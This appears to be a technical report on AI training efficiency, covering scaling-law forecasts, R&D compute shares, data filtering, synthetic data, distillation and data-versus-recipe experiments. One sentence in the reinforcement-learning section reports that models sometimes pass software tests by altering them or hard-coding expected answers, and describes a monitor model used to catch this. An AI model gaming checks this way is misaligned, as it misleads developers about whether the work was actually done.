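Forecasts get worse with distance. Delphi, a ladder of 88 runs from the open research project Marin, uses a single recipe throughout. *Meta Models* (2026) used the 81 smaller runs, of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, to predict seven runs of 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP. The average errors were:

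| Forecasting method | Average error in loss |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 0.149 |
| Delphi team's earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| Chinchilla formula corrected by TabPFN, a general model for tables of data | 0.009 |

The corrected formula was off by about 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP and by 0.032 at 10^23 FLOP, which is 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. With the exponents used earlier and a reducible loss of 1.0, an error of 0.032 equals the effect of a 1.24× efficiency gain, and an error of 0.149 equals the effect of a nearly 3× gain. Developers have to choose a forecasting method before seeing the large run, and that choice can matter more than the choice of training method they are trying to evaluate.

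Better forecasts would also let researchers stop unpromising tests early. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict how a training run would end from its first 20 percent. In one example, with a tiny one-layer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was off by 0.045 on average when given the loss curve and details of the run, and by 0.58 when given the curve alone. The details probably helped because they included the rest of the training plan. A single example with such a small model is weak evidence about frontier runs.

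### Predicting particular skills

Developers find it harder to predict what a model will be able to do. If a task takes ten steps and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. The underlying skill may therefore improve steadily across a series of increasingly large runs while the measured score stays near zero until the largest one.

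OpenAI partly avoided this problem when it predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It predicted the logarithm of the pass rate, which makes a change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 easy to see. It also excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Results from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted its performance well on most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

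For some skills, the trend changes direction as models grow. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. A forecast based on the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Such irregularities may be common. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably.

They suggest predicting the loss instead. According to research they cite, models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities even if they differ in size, architecture and hyperparameters, provided they were trained on the same data. A developer can then choose an optimizer by its effect on loss without forecasting every skill. This does not work for choosing between datasets, because models trained on different data may reach the same loss but learn different things.

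### Forecasting reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, developers long had no equivalent of the pretraining scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one based on the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out of training. A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so they used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

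R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Two methods can differ in how quickly they improve the model, how much they can improve it, or both.

The difference matters because a fast method may have a low ceiling. In a hypothetical case, two methods start at a pass rate of 20 percent with B equal to 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50 percent and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 60 percent and needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway:

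| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 58% |

A developer who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours and picked the method with the higher score would choose the wrong one. Fitting a curve to each run could reveal which method has the higher ceiling before it overtakes the other.

Khatri and colleagues also tested their methods in progressively larger runs, mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. They first tested individual choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, because some became unstable in longer runs. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Next they removed one component at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours, using the first half of each run to predict the second. Finally, they trained ScaleRL for 100,000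 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run.

Some choices clearly changed the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final calculation to 32-bit arithmetic in their early baseline, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference in the finished ScaleRL recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model. This variation is a reason to retest a method inside the recipe that will use it. Other choices followed the pattern in the hypothetical table. Small batches did better early on but fell behind with more compute, while longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling.

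Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by about ±0.02, so differences of that size between methods could easily be chance.

These forecasts are less ambitious than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. They predict the second half of a run from the first half of the same run, whereas OpenAI predicted the loss of a model trained with at least 10,000 times the compute of the smaller models it used for the forecast. Khatri and colleagues also measured success on problems from the same collection as the training problems, and they leave scaling laws that cover model size and pretraining compute to future work. Commercial runs are already much larger. Reflection AI trained Beam with reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. That is about 7 million GPU-hours, or 70 times as many as the largest ScaleRL run used, and on newer chips.

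The whole ScaleRL study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, at least four times as much as its largest run. The tests used less compute than trying every choice at full length would have, but more than the run they were designed to prepare for.

### How much developers spend on final runs

Companies rarely say how much of their compute goes to experiments. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their total spending on research and development (R&D) compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combined these totals with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train, and compared them with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

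| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For each dollar spent on a final run, OpenAI therefore spent about $9.40 on other research and development, MiniMax $3.40 and Z.ai $7.10.

To allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released about a quarter later. They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

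cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25 percent utilisation and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu did not know the true utilisation or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, mostly using pretraining utilisations between 15 and 35 percent and prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent but their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent, so their estimates are somewhat less certain for models that used a lot of it.

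The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Its estimated training cost is $18 million, but it could plausibly be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, close to the shares of the other two companies. This share is too low, though, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

The estimate for OpenAI is also rough. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research spending over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. For GPT-4.5, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of these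 ranges gives a cost of around $400 million, which is most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs, so an error about this one model would change the result considerably.

These shares measure dollars, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Chips are often idle during research, when jobs fail or researchers look for bugs. If final runs had 40 percent utilisation and everything else had 20 percent, the 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs would account for about 17.5 percent of the FLOP, which is still a small part of the total.

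OpenAI's compute spending outside final runs covers validation, basic research, the generation of synthetic data, and models that the company trained but never released. The ladder in the earlier example cost 0.9 times as much as a final run, which at OpenAI's ratio would be only a tenth of that spending. OpenAI may have tested far more than the example assumes, or spent most of the money on other things. The published figures don't show which, so they give only a high upper limit on the cost of testing methods.

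The split may also have changed since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The $50 billion includes the cost of running models for customers, so it can't be compared directly with the $5 billion.

### How much compute new methods took to develop

Many successful methods took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded the capacity of the hardware. About half the innovations needed no more compute than GPT-2's training run. The earlier figure of eight H100s comes from a separate count of the hardware.

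The costs vary enormously:

| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, such as dividing a model among many chips. Researchers can check that the answer is unchanged without training a model to the end, but they may need a lot of hardware for a short time. One such method took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

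The Transformer probably has the largest scale-dependent gain of any method on the list, yet its inventors developed it with less than a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP run. They didn't need to know how large its advantage would become, because it already beat the alternatives at small scale. It is therefore a poor guide to methods that do worse than the alternatives at small scale.

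Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each method's original paper, so the totals leave out most failed attempts and any later tests at larger scale. They can also omit large tests by the inventors. For example, DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model to confirm its scaling laws, and that run alone took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times Barnett's figure for the laws. The totals also exclude innovations that companies kept secret and everything in post-training.

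The totals may also overstate the compute that some of these methods required, because researchers with plenty of compute may use more than they need. Barnett argues on this basis that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, the total compute used to develop innovations that required a significant amount of it grew about 2.5× a year. The compute used in frontier training runs grew 5× a year, so the original experiments have been getting smaller relative to the runs that might use their results. If that continues, developers will have to extrapolate further from a published result or run more of the intermediate tests themselves.

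Barnett's low figures are compatible with high spending on research compute. Suppose a successful method takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP to develop, and 19 other ideas fail after using the same amount each. Together, the twenty ideas use 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer then tests the successful method at a tenth of the size of a 10^27 FLOP run, that test uses 10^26 FLOP, or 2,500 times as much as all the earlier work.

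## How better training data saves compute

Developers can also save compute by training on better text, without changing the model recipe. A training step takes the same compute whether the text is a mathematical proof or a cookie notice. Suppose only a fifth of the tokens in a raw collection of web pages help with the skill a benchmark tests, and filtering raises that share to three fifths. The model then trains on the same amount of useful text in a third of the steps, a 3× efficiency gain. The true gain would be somewhat smaller, because the model usually learns something from the other tokens too.

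Duplicates waste compute in a similar way. A model learns less from each further copy of a page, and may start to memorise it.

### From web page to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from private crawls. For its Beam model, Reflection AI started with 245 billion pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. The company sorted these by subject and then cut each group down in three steps. The table gives the trillions of tokens left after each one:

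| Stage | General English | Science and engineering | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by subject | 100.8 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 47.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Filtered by simple rules | 14.9 | 3.4 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Filtered by a quality classifier | 6.7 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Reflection kept about 7 percent of the general English text and about a third of the mathematics and science text. It processed other languages separately and did not use a quality classifier on the mathematics.

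**Extraction.** Before any of this, a program has to separate the readable text from the page's code, menus and notices. Common Crawl supplies already-extracted text, but a lot of the clutter remains. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared three extraction methods by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the text from each. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained on Common Crawl's own text averaged 20.7, and the models trained on text from two stricter programs averaged 24.1 and 24.5. Reflection wrote its own program because the usual ones often damage equations and code.

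**Deduplication.** Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so developers compare short numerical signatures. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how the company Hugging Face did this for FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They split each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computed 112 numbers from them. The chance that two pages agree on any one number equals their similarity s, the share of all their distinct sequences that appear in both. Penedo and colleagues divided the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group agreed. The chance of a match is therefore:

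1 − (1 − s^8)^14

This is about 5 percent for pages that are half alike, 77 percent at a similarity of 0.75 and 99 percent at 0.85.

Removing more duplicates is not always better. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots against one another, the trained model hardly improved. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90 percent of their text, and in the one they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. This may be because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better and kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

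**Simple rules.** Penedo and colleagues also dropped pages on which few lines end in punctuation, many lines are very short, or much of the text repeats. They chose these three rules from 16 candidates by training a model on the data each one left. But rules designed for prose can remove useful text of other kinds. Reflection found that a widely used set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the web tokens on technical subjects in its final dataset, so it sorted pages by subject before filtering them.

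A **quality classifier** is a small model that scores each page. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish random web pages from a mixture of worked answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. They then kept the tenth of the pages that most resembled the mixture. The classifier used only words and word pairs, but it beat several more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was useful. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. When Wikipedia pages served as the examples of good text instead, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 41.0 to 35.7. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited help in choosing training text.

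To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a smaller model to imitate those grades and used it to grade all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU-hours. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. The grading took little compute compared with a large training run. Beam's pretraining, for example, took up to about 4 million GPU-hours on newer chips.

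**Mixing.** Developers combine the filtered pages with other sources and decide how often to repeat each one. Beam's pretraining text was about 35 percent English web pages, 35 percent code, 24 percent science and engineering, and 5 percent web pages in other languages. Training went through the code 2.3 times on average and the English pages 1.5 times. Repeating the best pages most made training about 10 percent more efficient than sampling the same pages evenly.

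Data from reputable sources doesn't always improve a training set. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of a poorly filtered web dataset with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and similar sources, the average score rose from 23.7 to 25.9. The same change to their own filtered dataset lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.5.

*UberWeb* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, found that training on better English text improved results in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9 percent on average. Filtering a language's own text with methods designed for that language improved results much more, by up to 16.9 percent.

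Developers often use their best text most heavily near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. They do this because good text is scarce and little training remains that could overwrite what the model learns from it. After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on another 850 billion tokens, less than 4 percent as many as in pretraining. These were mostly new material on programming, science and mathematics.

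Researchers can also save compute by testing new data at the end of training. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a 1-billion-parameter model that had already seen 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, 30 percent of which came from the text they were testing. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The test measures how much the text helps late in training, which may differ from how much it helps when used throughout.

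### How much filtering saves

Li and colleagues designed DataComp-LM to measure the effect of data alone. Earlier comparisons of datasets often used models that also differed in architecture, settings or compute. DataComp-LM instead fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. It provided a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and tested the resulting models on 53 tasks.

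At the largest of these scales, a model trained on Li and colleagues' filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 51 percent on MMLU, while one trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent. Llama 2 7B scores 46 percent, though Meta used seven times as much compute to train it as the DCLM-Baseline model took. Li and colleagues then added code and mathematics to the web text and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, which scored 64 percent. Llama 3 8B scores 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

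The last comparison overstates the value of the data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, over 90 times the Chinchilla ratio, to get a good model that takes little compute to run. The last few trillion tokens probably improved the model only slightly, so training for that long was an inefficient way to reach 66 percent. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their models do less well on code and mathematics.

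Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb by training models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each. The educational text raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. A model needed 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to reach 33.6 percent on MMLU, compared with about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best open dataset on this test. That is about an eightfold reduction in tokens, but at a score less than nine points above guessing.

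Ultra-FineWeb uses a classifier whose example texts Wang and colleagues chose with their cheap late-training test. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of each dataset:

| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
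| Average of nine | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from science questions, and the score on HellaSwag hardly changes. Wang and colleagues forecast that their data would raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 26 to 59 percent. They based this on models of at most 0.8 billion parameters and did not train the larger one, so the forecast deserves little weight.

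Some later studies report efficiency gains directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, introduced BETR, a method that ranks web pages by how closely they resemble questions from the benchmarks' training sets. The researchers fitted scaling laws to over 500 models, each trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pipeline that keeps more of the web than DataComp-LM's does. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the pipeline's data needed 34 percent less compute to match the overall score of one trained on DataComp-LM's data. Reflection tested its English classifier against DataComp-LM's with everything else the same.

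| New data | Compared with | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix | MMLU | about 8× |
| BETR | Unfiltered text | Ten benchmarks | 4.7× |
| BETR | Strong existing filters | Ten benchmarks | 1.8×–2.8× |
| FLUX | DataComp-LM's data | Overall benchmark score | 1.5× |
| Beam's classifier | DataComp-LM's classifier | Loss on web text | 1.35× |

The choice of baseline explains much of the spread. On one of BETR's two pools of text, the gain was 4.7× over unfiltered text and 1.8× over DataComp-LM's filter, which implies that the older filter alone gave a gain of about 2.6× over unfiltered text. The gain also varies between benchmarks. On the other pool, BETR's gain over unfiltered text was 10.4× on the easier ARC questions but 1.8× on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

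All these models are tiny by frontier standards, and how much text to discard depends on the size of the run.

### Text written by models

Filtering can only select from what people have already written. Developers increasingly add synthetic data, and the simplest kind is rephrased web text. A model rewrites a page as, say, a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. This can bring out useful content in a badly written page and lets developers reuse a good page without repeating it word for word. Of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, 1.9 trillion are rephrased text.

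*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports some of the largest gains from rephrasing. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens of its data matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open dataset from 2023, which is a 7.7× gain. The gain was 2.7× against Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset. Results improved on nearly all of the 14 tasks.

These gains are ratios of training tokens and leave out the compute spent on rewriting. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, a third of what a model of the same size needs to train on them. A model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate them, nearly three times what the 8-billion-parameter model needs for training. Developers can use the text to train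 many models, however, so the rewriting compute per model may be small.

Models can also write new textbooks and exercises for training. Microsoft's Phi models, first released in 2023, made this approach well known. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 scores 70 percent on MMLU, four points above Llama 3 8B. Microsoft combined generated material with heavily filtered web text, so the score does not show how much each contributed.

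More recently, developers have put more effort into checking generated exercises. For Beam's late training stage, Reflection turned derivations in research papers into problems by supplying the context and withholding the result. It checked the answers against the source, by running code, or by comparing several models' solutions, then repaired or discarded the problems that failed. It also measured how often the model solved each problem and picked those that were difficult but not impossible.

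### Learning from a stronger model

In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies one correct next token at each position. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, supplies a probability for every possible token, and the smaller student learns to match them. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90 percent, "Sydney" 6 percent and "a" 2 percent. The student therefore learns which alternatives are plausible as well as which word came next. The quantity it minimises is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

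−(teacher's probability) × ln(student's probability)

A developer who can see only another model's written answers can train on them as ordinary text. This gives the student less information per token, but the answers may still be much better training data than typical web pages.

Counting only the student's compute can overstate how much distillation saves. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute, an apparent gain of over 30×. A developer who had neither model would need 103 percent of BERT's compute to train both.

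Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full cost. In simplified form it is:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each one trains on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is the compute for the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third is the compute for training the teacher.

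Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens. Its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. Suppose also that an ordinary model of the student's size would need 500 billion tokens, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP, to do as well. The apparent gain then depends on what the developer counts:

| Compute counted | FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 0.6 × 10^21 | 5× |
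| Also the teacher's predictions | 2.6 × 10^21 | 1.2× |
| Also the teacher's training | 14.6 × 10^21 | 0.2× |

In total, distillation takes about five times as much compute as ordinary training. If the developer stores the teacher's predictions and reuses them to train more students of this size, distillation breaks even at the sixth student.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When the teacher's training was counted and only one student was needed, ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient when a teacher already existed or had other uses, as long as the student's training compute was not too large. With enough compute, ordinary training caught up even when the teacher's compute was not counted. A better teacher could also produce a worse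 student, because its predictions became too hard for the student to imitate.

If a company already has a large model, it is still reasonable to leave out the compute used to train that teacher when estimating how much compute one more small model takes.

### Experts, environments and trial and error

The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to supply good answers for training, but it can pay people to write them. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, describes job listings for people to write realistic securities filings, draft market research or turn old files into polished Word documents. Experts also explain their reasoning and write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a model's work. According to the essay, each skill involves hundreds of experts or more.

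Their examples give the model some initial chance of success, which reinforcement learning can then increase. For this the developer needs environments, each consisting of a task, a workspace such as a copy of a software project, and a way to check the result. Reflection collected several million tasks from open sources, outside suppliers and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. It rejected tasks that had unclear instructions or unreliable checks, and tasks on which the model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Beam made over 100 million attempts, roughly 100 per task.

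The essay calls reinforcement learning "a kind of synthetic data generation". The model makes many attempts, the check picks out the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The developer uses compute to get correct solutions that nobody had to write.

The compute needed to find a correct solution depends on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 1 percent, the model needs about 100 attempts for each correct solution. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on one, so finding the solution takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it. At a success rate of 50 percent, finding it takes two thirds as much compute as training on it. A stronger model therefore needs less compute to produce this kind of data, which is one way that compute used for pretraining saves compute later.

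Reinforcement learning differs from training on a fixed dataset in that it also makes failed attempts less likely and draws new attempts from the model as it improves. Its results also depend on reliable checks, because models sometimes pass a software test by altering it or by writing the expected answer into the code. Reflection had another model look for such tricks, gave no credit for them, and updated that model's instructions as Beam found new ones.

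### Broader ability or a closer fit to the test

A higher score may mean that a model is more capable in general or that its training text was more like the test. The BETR experiments compared the two directly. The researchers chose pages to match either ten standard benchmarks or 39 others, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens of each, and tested both models on both sets:

| How pages were chosen | Score on the ten | Score on the 39 |
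|---|---|---|
| To match the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DataComp-LM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with DataComp-LM's filter, matching the ten benchmarks raised the score on them by 1.7 points but lowered the score on the others by 2.1. Part of BETR's advantage on the ten therefore comes from a closer fit to those tests. The 39 benchmarks in the last row come from the set that Li and colleagues used to evaluate their own data, so that comparison isn't quite neutral. Matching a single benchmark had a much stronger effect. In shorter runs, models scored 53 percent on MMLU when trained on pages chosen to match it, but only 29 percent when the pages were chosen to match HellaSwag.

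Less deliberate choices of data also favour some tests over others. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and science questions, while those trained on DataComp-LM's data did better on HellaSwag and another common-sense test. A mixture of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DataComp-LM data kept most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage. Penedo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the loss. FineWeb-Edu made models better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and Reddit posts. Measured on the web pages and Reddit posts, its efficiency gain over FineWeb would be less than 1×.

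Training text sometimes contains benchmark questions. When Li and colleagues removed text that matched MMLU questions and retrained, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 percent. But such checks look for matching words, so they can miss reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied training examples that have the same content as a test question in different words. Training on them raised scores even on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Text on similar topics that did not duplicate a question had no such effect. This is a particular concern with synthetic data, because a model that rephrases text may also reword test questions in it.

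There is also evidence of broader gains. Reflection used no search or browsing tasks in the first 83 percent of Beam's reinforcement learning. Yet between the 27 and 83 percent points, the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. Beam trained only on mathematics, science and programming for much of that time, so it is unlikely to have improved because its training tasks closely resembled the test.

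## Experiments that separate data from model design

Old and new models usually differ in both data and recipe, so comparing them can't show which one improved performance. In an August 2025 essay that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of the improvement came from data. The essay's main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better.

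Millidge compared Qwen3 to a student drilled for one exam since birth. Its training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Llama 2 may well have learned more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests this. In this argument, "better" data therefore means data that is closer to what people want to measure.

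The essay rests on Millidge's experience in the field, and the example is not a controlled comparison. Qwen3 models trained on more text than Llama 2 models, as well as different text, so they took more compute to train at the same size. Millidge proposed a cleaner test in which researchers take an old and a new recipe and an old and a new corpus, and train each recipe on each corpus with the same compute. They can then measure the effect of the corpus under each recipe. If the two results differ, the value of the data depends on the recipe. Millidge suggested the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, as the old data, and expected the datasets to matter most.

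### A grid of recipes and corpora

A year later, Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe and a public corpus to represent the state of public knowledge. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in architecture, optimizer, initialization, learning-rate schedule and other settings. The corpora run from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data built from pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, to Ultra-FineWeb.

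Patel and Han trained models using combinations of these recipes and corpora, with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The largest budget is roughly half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-1. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and converted the differences in score into efficiency gains.

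At 10^19 FLOP, a developer who kept the recipe fixed and switched from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one could reach the same score with about a twelfth of the compute, a gain of 12.0×. Six years of better recipes gave a gain of 3.7×.

| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51× | 12.0× | 3.6 |
| Recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× | 1.9 |
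| Product of the two | 1.9× | 44× | 5.5 |
| Both changed together | 1.57× | 15× | 3.9 |

Data supplied about two thirds of the efficiency gain, or 3.6 of the 5.5 doublings. Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model improvements, which is the ratio of a 12.0-fold gain from data to a 3.7-fold gain from models. That ratio overstates data's share because efficiency gains multiply, so counting doublings is a fairer comparison.

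### Why the two gains don't multiply to 44×

The last row of the table shows that when the recipe and the corpus advance together, the gain is 1.57× a year. This compounds to about 15×, a third of the 44× that the separate gains imply. Yet Patel and Han also report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. A formula that adds points for the recipe and points for the corpus explains 88 percent of the variance in OLMES scores.

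The 88 percent figure doesn't rule out a substantial overlap between the effects, because an additive formula can still fit well when effects overlap. The findings seem to conflict because, if scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, adding points is the same as multiplying gains, and perfectly independent effects would give 44×. But suppose seven recipes and seven corpora each improve in equal yearly steps, and the overlap grows until it cuts the final gain from 44× to 15×. With no noise, the additive formula would still explain about 97 percent of the variance across the 49 combinations, because the overlap is large only where both the recipe and the corpus are recent.

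Another possible explanation is that benchmark scores don't rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the same gain in points is worth more compute at some scores than at others. The combined trend is also based on few data points, so one weak corpus or recipe in the middle of the period could flatten it. Until someone repeats the experiment with more seeds, 15× is the safer figure for total progress because it comes from changing the corpus and the recipe together.

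If the overlap is real, data's share of the progress depends on which change comes first. Starting from 2019, switching the corpus first gives a 12× gain, and the new recipe then adds only 1.25×. Switching the recipe first gives a 3.7× gain, and the new corpus then adds about 4.1×. Data's share of the doublings is 92 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second, so it is at least half in either order. "About two thirds" is a reasonable summary, but it is no more correct mathematically than the other two figures.

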